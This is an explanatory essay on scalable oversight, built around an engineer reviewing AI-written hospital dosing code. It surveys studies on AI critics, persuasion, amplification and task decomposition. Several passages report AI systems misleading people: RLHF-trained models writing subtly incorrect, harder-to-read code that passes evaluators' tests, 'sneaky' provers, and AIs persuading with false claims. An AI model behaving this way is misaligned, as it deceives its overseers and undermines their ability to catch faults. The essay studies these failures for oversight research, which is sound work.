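| Approves everything | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 90% | 10.0% |

Persuasive help raises a reviewer's accuracy from 69 to 83 percent because most changes are sound, but it also doubles the number of faulty changes she approves. She could get the same figures without help by rolling a die for each change she was about to reject and approving it unless the die came up five or six. The persuasive help therefore gives her no information about which changes are faulty.

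Accuracy is a bad measure here because a reviewer who approved everything would score highest. A better measure is the approval rate for sound changes divided by the approval rate for faulty ones. This ratio is 1.75 without help (70 percent divided by 40 percent), about 1.1 with persuasive help and 4.5 with informative help. Before review, the odds that a change is sound are 9 to 1. An approval multiplies those odds by the ratio, raising them to about 16 to 1 without help, 10 to 1 with persuasive help and 40 to 1 with informative help. Reviewers in all three cases vouch for the changes they approve, but an approval based on persuasive help protects patients little more than no review would.

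A critic can also persuade the reviewer to reject changes. If it keeps inventing plausible bugs, she will reject more faulty changes and more sound ones, and again she may not get better at telling them apart.

### Showing reviewers evidence or verdicts

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims with the help of either a language model or a search engine. The workers relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues doubt that such explanations can replace reading the passages a search finds.

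In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built an AI that splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, its verdicts were right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human vote was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

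The researchers then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output for these hard sentences. Raters who saw the search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, did better than unaided raters when the AI's verdict was right (79.3 against 71.3 percent) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0 against 61.5 percent). Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right about 86 percent of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, despite an on-screen warning that the output could be misleading.

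So the quotations improved discrimination, while the reasoning and verdict mostly increased agreement with the AI. A rater can weigh a quotation for herself, whatever the AI concluded from it. With a majority vote of raters who saw only the search results and quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent. (The researchers chose the cut-off for low confidence using the same sentences, so the combined figures may be slightly too high.)

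The benefit did not last after raters had more practice. Individual raters' accuracy without help rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on the full set of sentences. The quotations then made no significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's full output made raters less accurate. A hospital that tested a helper once and kept using it for years could end up with one that does harm.

Two studies from 2026 tested AI help on a wider range of tasks. In one, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues took questions on which GPT-5-mini had little confidence and showed people the two answers it considered most likely, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the AI's own 37.7 percent. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and 5.3 points, which could be chance, on questions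 it got wrong.

In the larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people judged 3,957 items, including conversations in which an AI might be lying. Without help, committees of three correctly answered 36.7 percent of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet got wrong. When they saw three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a reason for each, this fell to 20.6 percent, or from about 500 questions to about 280. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on the questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

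Copying Sonnet's answers at random would have been less harmful. If the unaided committees had replaced their own answers with Sonnet's on a randomly chosen 31 percent of the questions, they would have improved just as much where Sonnet was right and still corrected about 25 percent of its errors. Help from Gemini, which split each question into parts, did somewhat better than random copying but also left people correcting far fewer errors.

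Some of the tasks resemble the engineer's. The committees recognised 89.7 percent of the detailed unsafe plans for AI agents without help, but only 81.2 percent with Sonnet's suggestions. They also became more accurate on safe plans, so they were approving more plans of both kinds. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't prove that the help caused these changes. On two of the eight datasets, the helpers could not search the web, while the AIs whose errors they counted could.

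### Work that is hard to check

The system under review may itself have learned to persuade. Companies commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that this can unintentionally teach a model to convince people it is right when it is wrong. On a programming task, models learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators had designed. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. If the hospital's coding AI has learned the same habits, its code will look better than it is, because it will pass the engineer's tests and contain fewer of the bugs she knows to look for.

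Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. They began by rewarding it only for right answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew long and largely unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The researchers then trained two models in alternation:

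1. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A much larger prover practises two roles. In its helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

After several rounds, the verifier was harder to fool, and people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those the prover had written before this training. The prover also solved more problems than at the start, but fewer than when the researchers rewarded only right answers. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. For a dosing system, it could mean choosing between code that is more often right and code that the engineer can check.

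The mistakes in the sneaky solutions became subtler and people caught fewer of them, although this finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say may be flawed. Training the model to convince the verifier thus made both correct and wrong solutions more convincing to people. The method helps the engineer only if her model really is trying to be correct. It also needs training problems with known answers and a verifier of the right size. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check.

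*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate model to translate the solver's solutions into a checkable form. The translations appear easier to check and accuracy doesn't fall, but they haven't yet been carefully tested with human readers. A translation also has to match the original, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did not match its Lean proof.

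### Out-arguing champion debaters

People may not notice when a helper stops informing them and starts persuading them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AIs with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Both the AIs and the debaters held text conversations with members of the public about British policy questions. The debaters chose the questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat, and the AIs moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

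The AIs' main advantage was the amount they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

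Across the different groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied, and false claims were as strongly associated with feeling that they had learned a lot as true claims were. In the work on code critics, too, longer lists of claims included more real bugs and more invented ones. A long list of objections may well contain the fault the engineer needs to know about, but she still has to check the items to find it, even if the list makes her feel well informed.

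Feeling informed was also a poor guide to the truth in four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it and was allowed to lie. The AI changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated it as more informative when it argued for the theory. However, large changes of belief were more common when it argued against the theory, and a later correction could undo the false belief.

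These conversations differ from a code review because policy questions have no answer key and nobody asked the participants to test what they heard. The AIs' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. But the engineer has to decide by tomorrow evening, when most of the effect would remain.

The hospital could test whether a helper informs the engineer using the method of McAleese and colleagues. It could plant faults in some code changes, mix these changes with sound ones, and count how many of each kind she approves with and without the helper. It would need to include cases where the helper is wrong, since an average over all cases can hide the damage done in those. But the hospital's programmers can plant only faults they understand, and the engineer most needs help with faults none of them would recognise.

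## How do iterated amplification and task decomposition work, and how well?

Even when a critic lists possible faults, the change is still too big for the hospital engineer to judge. Task decomposition breaks a job like this into questions small enough for a person to answer. Iterated amplification uses such questions to train a model. A person works on hard problems with help from copies of the model, and the model then learns to produce the person's answers on its own. Both methods assume that someone who can't do a hard task can still divide it up and combine the results.

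### The amplification loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the loop for a model that answers questions:

1. A person receives a hard question and thinks of a smaller one whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the current model answers the smaller question.
3. She asks more subquestions in the same way, up to a fixed number.
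4. She combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
5. The model trains on many pairs of original questions and final answers, until it can give such answers directly.
6. The improved model becomes her new assistant, and the process repeats.

For example, she might have to choose between two designs for a city's transit system. She could ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. She could then split the cost question into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Finally, she has to decide how much extra cost a better service is worth, which is a value judgment. No outside score defines a good answer, so the model has to learn what counts as one from the way she combines the parts. Programs that teach themselves Go improve through a similar loop, but the rules of Go determine who won each game.

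At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only the questions she could answer alone. The model learns to imitate her answers. She can then use its help to answer slightly harder questions, and it learns to answer those too. Training makes progress as long as the person and several copies of the model together do a little better than one copy alone.

A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it produces the training data in her place, which spares her most of this work. She keeps supplying new examples because her assistant's answers change as the assistant improves.

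### People consulting copies of themselves

If the loop ran forever and nothing went wrong, it would approach an ideal called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on down an endless tree.

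If Hugh passed every question on unchanged, nobody in the tree would do any work. One reader of the post suggested that he answer the questions he can and split up only those he can't. If he were asked to prove a conjecture, he might realise he could prove it using three smaller results. He would ask for a proof of each, and the copies below him would do the same until they reached results they could prove unaided.

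Another reader asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each person had one day and could ask the level below ten questions. That comes to 1,111,111,111 days of work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that this would be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic. The reader answered that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. They disagree about whether that much total work can achieve much when no one person thinks for longer than a day.

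Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. Some bad trees also fit the definition, such as one in which every copy receives an answer that brainwashes him into giving the same answer. A real system would have to replace Hugh with a model's predictions of him. It could then be no more capable than the model, and Christiano suspected it would be less so. A cautious Hugh would make the system safer but weaker, and Christiano didn't know whether it could be both safe and as capable as the model allowed.

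### Splitting, errors and training

Amplification works only if hard tasks split into easy ones, errors do not build up, and training preserves what the person checked.

Christiano and colleagues defend the assumption that tasks can be split up by noting that organisations often far outperform any single member. Copies of a model should be easier to organise than staff, because they have no rival interests and can work one after another. The comparison is a little generous, since employees also spend years learning how their firm's work fits together.

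After training, the model answers directly instead of working through subquestions. Christiano and colleagues expect that it may reach its answers in a completely different way from the person who taught it. They regard this as an advantage because working piece by piece is often inefficient. But even if a person approved every step in the training examples, she may not have approved any of the steps the model now takes. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which, as an extra safeguard, the person and her copies also inspect the model from time to time as it changes.

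MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a critique of Christiano's approach arguing that his replies to some objections make other problems worse. Its author could see no concrete setup in which the whole scheme works. Fixing one problem can indeed worsen another. Smaller questions are easier to answer reliably, but there are more of them, and splitting the task and combining the answers become harder.

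### A hundred steps at 99 percent

Suppose a task has 100 independent steps, each with a 99 percent chance of being right. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The engineer might divide her forty thousand lines into 400 pieces of 100 lines each. If each review is 99 percent reliable, she will get four verdicts wrong on average, and the chance that all 400 are correct is less than 2 percent.

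The same thing can happen as amplification adds levels. If an answer depends on ten subanswers that are each 99 percent reliable, all ten are right about 90 percent of the time. If another answer depends on ten answers like that one, all 100 subanswers beneath it are right about 37 percent of the time. With one more level there are 1,000 subanswers, and the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 23,000.

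Repeating the work helps a great deal. If three independent reviewers judge each step and the majority decides, a step goes wrong only when at least two of them are mistaken, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. The chance that every step is right then becomes:

| Steps | One reviewer | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 400 | 1.8% | 89% | 99.6% |
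| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | 99% |

Voting depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If three copies of a model misread the same line in the same way, a vote among them changes nothing. Voting can even lower accuracy. If three copies err independently and each has only a 40 percent chance of getting a step right, the majority is right 35 percent of the time. *Universality and security amplification* similarly considers copies of a person, each of whom might feel an urge to do harm once in a million days. The others would outvote him, but some situations might lead many copies astray at once.

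Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested redundancy on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a language model produced one move, and the researchers kept asking for the same move until one answer led every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

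pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If p is 99 percent, a lead of three votes gives only about a 34 percent chance of getting every move right. A lead of four raises this to 99 percent and takes about four votes per move. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical.

The system has to vote at each small step, though. If it voted on stretches of 1,000 moves instead, it would hardly ever produce two correct stretches, and the cost would be more than 10,000 times higher.

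Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and required a lead of three votes. The model got about one move in a thousand wrong, but the system completed all the moves without an error. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting, so the mistakes were not fully independent. Discarding answers that were badly formatted or unusually long removed some of these shared mistakes.

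The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every step has one right answer, so the system can count matching votes. The researchers also defined the steps in advance and put the winning strategy in every prompt. The experiment shows that a system can use redundancy to carry out a known plan almost perfectly, but the engineer has no such plan for finding the faults in her code.

### Toy algorithms

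Christiano and colleagues tested the full amplification loop on five small computing problems. In one of them, the model has to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. To find its position after 32 shuffles, the model can split the question into two: where the item is after 16 shuffles, and then where an item in that position will be after another 16.

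The model trained with amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. Those models needed tens of millions of examples, while for each task amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question and combine the results. However, amplification took about twice as much computation per question. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because each answer depends on several answers from the level below being correct.

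A short program split up the tasks, and no person took part in the experiments. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

The research organisation Ought tested people to study factored cognition, the idea that a group can do complex thinking even if each member sees only a small part of the problem. Its main experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert.

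An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert built an argument for the claim from subclaims, each supported by quotations. Another expert added quotations as evidence against each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

The experiment covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the claim did no better than guessing. When each argument was split into about four steps, the judges together accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, and were right 69 percent of the time. When they saw the claim and its quotations in a single step, they were right 65 percent of the time. The experiment was too small to show whether the extra steps helped.

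These figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the voting rule after seeing the data. The choice mattered because judges disagreed widely about the same step. The rule behind the 69 percent was very strict. Roughly, a claim failed if any judge thought any step very unlikely. A more ordinary rule accepted half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones. Acceptance multiplied the odds that a claim was true by about ten under the strict rule, but by only about 1.5 under the ordinary one.

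The strict rule also rejected most of the true claims. Every extra step that has to pass gives a true claim another chance to fail, as in the repeated checks that Zhang and colleagues analysed.

Splitting up the task caused some of the wrong verdicts. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists, citing quotations where the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats". Other remarks scattered through the review made it fairly clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no short quotation could show this. In eight of the nine false claims that passed under the ordinary rule, judges failed to notice that evidence was missing, which is hard to point out with a quotation. Ought thought that larger trees and rebuttals in the critic's own words would help, but did not test either change in this experiment.

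### Summarising a novel from its parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried decomposition on a larger task. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, which were far too long for the model to read at once. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and the model trained on their preferences. These people judged each summary only against the text it was made from, so they didn't have to read the book. Otherwise, each judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much.

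To evaluate the finished summaries, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15 percent scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too. But the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones on average, and they often read like lists of events.

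Summaries of whole books scored lower than any of the separate steps that produced them, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final version. Extra training on the upper levels, where the model combines summaries, did not help. A model trained only on the opening section of each book did about as well as one trained on the full book.

Missing context caused some of the mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that the model would miss themes that build up through many small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. A dosing fault could be missed in the same way if it arises from several small oddities in distant parts of the code.

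GPT-3 was much weaker than today's models, which can read a whole novel at once. Books no longer need to be split up for the model to read them. But decomposition was also meant to help people, who still can't read everything a model produces.

### Letting a model do the splitting

Wu and colleagues divided books by a fixed rule, and in the other trials people or hand-written programs divided the tasks. More recent work trains models to do this. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) trains a model to split up programs so that people can repair them, based on how feasible and how fast the repairs become. This is close to what the engineer needs, because it rewards the model for dividing code in a way that is useful to her.

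*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a superhuman model split a task into parts that a human-level AI can solve and judge, then combine the results. The model would earn rewards for good parts and for a final answer that passes an automatic check. People would regularly retrain the human-level AI to keep up with changes in their values.

Mai and colleagues give an example of how this could fail. An AI has to book a restaurant that suits a group of friends. It has three routines: one asks a person which restaurants they like, one finds a restaurant everybody likes, and one books a table. If the AI books a table at every restaurant anyone mentions before it looks for one they all like, the friends end up with many unwanted reservations, even though each routine worked properly.

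The proposal therefore depends on what Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalization, the hypothesis that a model rewarded for acceptable parts will also combine them acceptably. They suggest allowing only simple ways of combining parts and not making the parts too small, because splitting a task too finely shifts the difficulty to combining the parts. They report no experiments. A later project page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, still lists the hypothesis as an open question, along with whether the model that splits tasks would learn to exploit its reward.

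Other researchers train models on decomposed tasks simply to improve performance. *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026) uses two models for long tasks on websites. The first learns to write a list of subtasks by imitating a teacher model's lists, and the second learns to choose each action given that list. The first model sees only the instruction and the first screenshot when it writes the list, so it has to plan before seeing most of the pages.

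*StructRL* (2026) tested how much it matters which model splits kitchen tasks into subtasks for robots, such as putting a kettle on the stove and then on the lit burner. The trained robots succeeded 49.1 percent of the time when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the subtasks and 45.7 percent when Qwen3.5-9B, a much weaker model, wrote them. So a weaker model can do a usable job of splitting these tasks, though most of them need only two or three subtasks and progress is easy to see.

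### Rewarding each step

Process supervision rewards a model for each step of its work, while outcome supervision rewards only the final result. Outcome supervision can therefore reward a wrong argument that reaches the right answer by luck. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two methods on competition mathematics. They had people label individual steps in a model's solutions as right or wrong, and trained a second model to predict the labels. When the second model chose the best of many attempted solutions to each problem, its choice was correct 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a model trained only on final answers.

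Step-by-step rewards also suit AI agents, which may take dozens of actions before anyone knows whether they have succeeded. A single score for the whole attempt makes it hard to tell which actions helped. Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, divide the score among subtasks, compare several attempts at each one, and give most of the credit to actions near the point that decided it. On a set of simulated science experiments, each training step took 10.9 percent less time than with a single score. Faster training doesn't show whether a person could follow the agent's steps.

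A person or a model still has to judge the steps. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) marks each of an agent's steps +1 if it is correct and makes progress, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After a wrong step, every later step that relies on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake. A judge who sees only one step, as in Ought's experiment, could not apply this rule because she would not know that an earlier step was wrong.

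GPT-5.5 came closest to reproducing people's marks. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did noticeably worse, and the researchers concluded that smaller models were not yet good enough for such detailed supervision. So splitting a task into steps doesn't always make it easy enough for a weaker judge. The people whose marks served as the standard could also judge these steps themselves, but the engineer often can't judge code that uses methods nobody on her team knows.

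## Does understanding every step amount to understanding the decision?

Suppose the hospital engineer has all the time she wants. She divides the forty thousand lines into 400 pieces, learns whatever methods they use, and works through every line without making a mistake. She then has excellent grounds for believing that each piece does its job. Whether she also understands the change depends on what understanding is, which philosophers disagree about.

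### What philosophers mean by understanding

In 2016 Alison Hills proposed that understanding why something is so is a matter of having certain abilities. Take a house that burned down because its wiring was faulty. On her account, someone who understands why it burned down can:

1. follow another person's explanation of the fire;
2. explain the fire in her own words;
3. conclude from the state of the wiring that a fire was likely;
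4. draw similar conclusions about a similar fault in another house;
5. give the wiring as the reason when asked about the fire;
6. give the right reason for a similar fire elsewhere.

Someone who has only read "faulty wiring" in a report can name the cause, but she may not be able to do much else on the list.

Jonathan Kvanvig and Linda Zagzebski put more weight on connections. For Kvanvig, people understand a subject when they grasp how the pieces of information about it explain and support one another, even if that information is true only by luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), he imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn all the false statements in a history book into true ones, and holds that this reader could come to understand the history. Duncan Pritchard and others object that understanding has to come from a reliable source.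 If Kvanvig is right, the engineer could understand the change from an unreliable account that happened to be correct, but her understanding would lack warrant.

Zagzebski thinks that people who understand something can tell that they do and can put their reasons into words. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, denies that understanding is transparent in this way, and work by the psychologist Frank Keil supports him. People often think they understand how a helicopter gets off the ground or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong. So the engineer can't tell whether she understands just by asking herself whether she feels that she does.

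Grimm complained in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal* (2005) that philosophers usually don't explain what "grasping" a connection involves. In *Understanding and Coming to Understand*, Lynch attributes to many philosophers the view that it means knowing what depends on what. A mechanic who understands engines, for example, can make sense of one she has never seen and say how changing one part would affect the others. Emily Sullivan doubts that this takes any special ability, since even knowing that a traffic light is red requires being able to notice when it isn't. She may be right, but it remains an open question whether someone who has checked every step has this ability.

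A small example from Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, suggests that she may not. The number 5 is a sum of two squares (4 + 1), and so is 13 (9 + 4). Their product, 65, is one too (49 + 16). This always happens, because

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone who knows school algebra can multiply out both sides and confirm that they are equal, but the formula seems to come from nowhere. Avigad's other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. The norm of such a number is a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The product of two sums of two squares is therefore the norm of another such number, and so is also a sum of two squares.

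Someone who understands the proof with norms can adapt it to numbers of the form a² + 2b². She can replace i with a square root of −2 and see that the product of two such numbers again has that form. For example, 3 × 11 = 33 = 5² + 2 × 2². If asked about sums of three squares, she will at least notice that her proof doesn't carry over. The theorem is false in that case, because 3 and 5 are both sums of three squares (if zero counts as a square) and 15 is not.

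A person who has only checked the algebra has to start again with each new case. She can follow the explanation and repeat it, but she lacks the abilities Hills describes for handling similar cases. She sees how each line follows from the one before, but not how the lines fit together or which features of the theorem the result depends on. Although the accounts differ in many ways, they all imply that she understands less than the person who knows about norms.

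### The case for building understanding from parts

Checking the steps probably contributes something to understanding, since mathematicians read long proofs a part at a time and come to understand them. Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, explain how reading the parts can lead to understanding the whole. On their account, understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it.

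For example, suppose someone wants to prove that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. She splits the problem into two smaller goals, one for even numbers and one for odd, and proves each with a line or two of algebra. Her plan is a tree with the theorem at the top, the two cases below it and the individual inferences at the bottom. To understand the proof, a reader has to recover this tree and also see why each goal splits the way it does. Here, the theorem splits into even and odd cases because that is a standard way to prove something about all whole numbers.

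A reader can reconstruct a proof's plan one branch at a time. *Practical Online Assessment of Mathematical Proof* (2020) offers students a checklist to apply to each structural part of a proof they identify. On Hamami and Morris's account, a reader understands a proof to the degree that she has reconstructed its plan, so she can say exactly which parts she hasn't understood yet.

Avigad compares a reader of mathematics to a worker assembling a large machine at a small table, who builds one part, puts it aside and fetches the pieces for the next. This works if the machine is modular, so that he needs to know only what a finished part does and how it connects to the rest. Programmers rely on similar modularity in well-written programs. The engineer could group her 400 pieces into 20 modules of 20, and a summary of each module would let her think about the whole program without holding 40,000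 lines in her head.

Leaving out detail can even help understanding. Hamami and Morris quote the logician John Alan Robinson, who thought a reader has to ignore the details of a proof to see its overall plan. So omitting detail is not a flaw in a summary, as long as the summary keeps whatever the plan depends on.

This is a good case for composition, but the understanding here comes from the plan. A checker goes line by line and never has to ask what a line is for. Planning often runs in a different order. Hamami and Morris point out that someone planning a flight usually chooses the bus to the airport last, though they take it first. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) reports that Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos observed people reading proofs both zoom in to confirm that each step followed and zoom out to look at the main steps. An engineer who approves 400 correct pieces has checked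 each step without looking at the overall plan.

### What the steps leave out

In the 1620s, Descartes worried about long deductions. He argued in his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind* that someone who has worked out how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E does not yet see how A relates to E, and can't work it out without remembering all the earlier results. His remedy was to run through the chain repeatedly, faster each time, until he seemed to see the whole at once.

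This might work for four links. But at one line a second, the engineer needs eleven hours to read her code once, and by the end she will have forgotten the beginning.

A perfect memory would solve Descartes's problem, but not the one Henri Poincaré raised in 1908. He observed that most people who have checked every inference in a proof still want to know why the inferences come in that order. Until they know, the steps seem "engendered by caprice". Rebecca Morris's *Motivated proofs* (2020) distinguishes two things such a reader is missing: what task a step performs, and how someone could reasonably have thought of it.

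Every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 13 or 29, is a sum of two squares. Don Zagier's proof of this theorem is one sentence long, and *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) reports that many mathematicians can easily verify it but still struggle to understand it. The mathematician William Thurston thought people had objected to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem for much the same reason. In his view, they felt "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof", and mostly did not doubt the result.

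Gupta and Pruthi also discuss a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter, in which somebody builds a computer out of dominoes that pop back up after they fall, and uses it to test whether a number is prime. If the computer finds a divisor, a certain row of dominoes falls. When the input is 641, that row stays up. An observer who follows every domino can explain this by saying that the dominoes next to the row didn't fall, because the ones next to those didn't fall either, and so on. This is true, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime. Somebody who knows that the row stays up for primes can immediately predict that it will stay up for 643, which is also prime, and fall for 642. The observer who knows only the dominoes would have to follow the whole process again.

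Software has properties like this too. Suppose the coding AI programs each ward's computer to keep its own copy of the table of dose limits and refresh it every six hours. The wards can then keep working when the hospital's network fails, but a new limit can take up to six hours to reach them. Separate pieces of code make the copy, set the timer and look up the limit, and each is correct. Someone who reads them weeks apart may never notice that a ward could still be using an old limit three hours after the pharmacist lowers it.

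A careful reader of the whole program could work out the delay, since it follows from the three pieces together. But nothing in the code shows the reason for it. The software could have asked a central computer for the limit each time, but this would fail whenever the network did. The engineer can't judge whether the delay is acceptable without knowing what the hospital gains from it.

Karl Popper thought that someone could follow a scientific theory without understanding it. A student can easily picture Niels Bohr's proposal that electrons jump between fixed orbits, yet find it completely arbitrary. According to Popper, she understands the theory only when she knows what problem it was meant to solve, which was to explain why atoms give off light only at certain sharp frequencies.

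A summary at each level can carry this kind of information upward, but only if its writer knows what will matter higher up. "Refreshes the dose table regularly" is an accurate summary of the timer, but it leaves out the six hours. The AI could also write down why it chose local copies, as good programmers do, which would help, but somebody would then have to check whether the stated reason is correct.

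The AI may also have had no reason for choosing local copies. Hamami and Morris accept that a reader can understand a proof whose author found it by luck, because the reader can work out a sensible plan for it herself. The engineer could likewise see that local copies protect the wards from network failures, even if the AI used them only because similar programs do. She would then understand the code, but not why the AI wrote it that way.

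### Checking everything and checking a sample

Someone who has checked every piece herself is in the best position to understand the change, because she has seen everything in the code and can go back and look for the plan. Hamami and Morris would measure her progress by the share of the plan she has reconstructed, perhaps giving more weight to the parts that take harder reasoning. For the engineer, weighting the parts by how much harm they could do would make more sense. She could understand 99 percent of the plan and still miss the delay, which could injure a patient.

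With the decision due tomorrow evening, she might check 40 of the 400 pieces instead. If she picks them at random and finds no faults, she learns something about the code as a whole, because if 28 or more pieces were faulty, she would have had less than a 5 percent chance of missing them all. But if only one piece is faulty, she has a 90 percent chance of missing it. She has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking all three pieces that together cause the delay.

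A random sample is also a poor way to learn the plan, since most of the pieces she draws will be details. To understand the program, she should read the parts near the top of the tree and the places where modules exchange information. But the coding AI could guess that she would look there, and she can't infer much from those parts about how many faults the rest contains. She probably needs to read the chosen parts to understand the program and a random sample to justify trusting it, and she has only one evening for both.

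### Four hundred reviewers

The hospital could also hire 400 reviewers and give each one piece. Every step would then have a person who understands it, as in Ought's experiment with film reviews, but nobody would have seen the whole.

John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that much of science already works like this. He described a physics paper with 99 authors that reported how long certain particles last. No author could have done the experiment alone, and some would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. In his view, either an individual physicist can know the result without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

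Both are plausible for knowledge, but an individual can't borrow understanding so easily. A physicist may know the result because her colleagues are reliable, but their reliability doesn't let her say how a different detector calibration would have changed it. If anyone understands the whole experiment, it may have to be the group.

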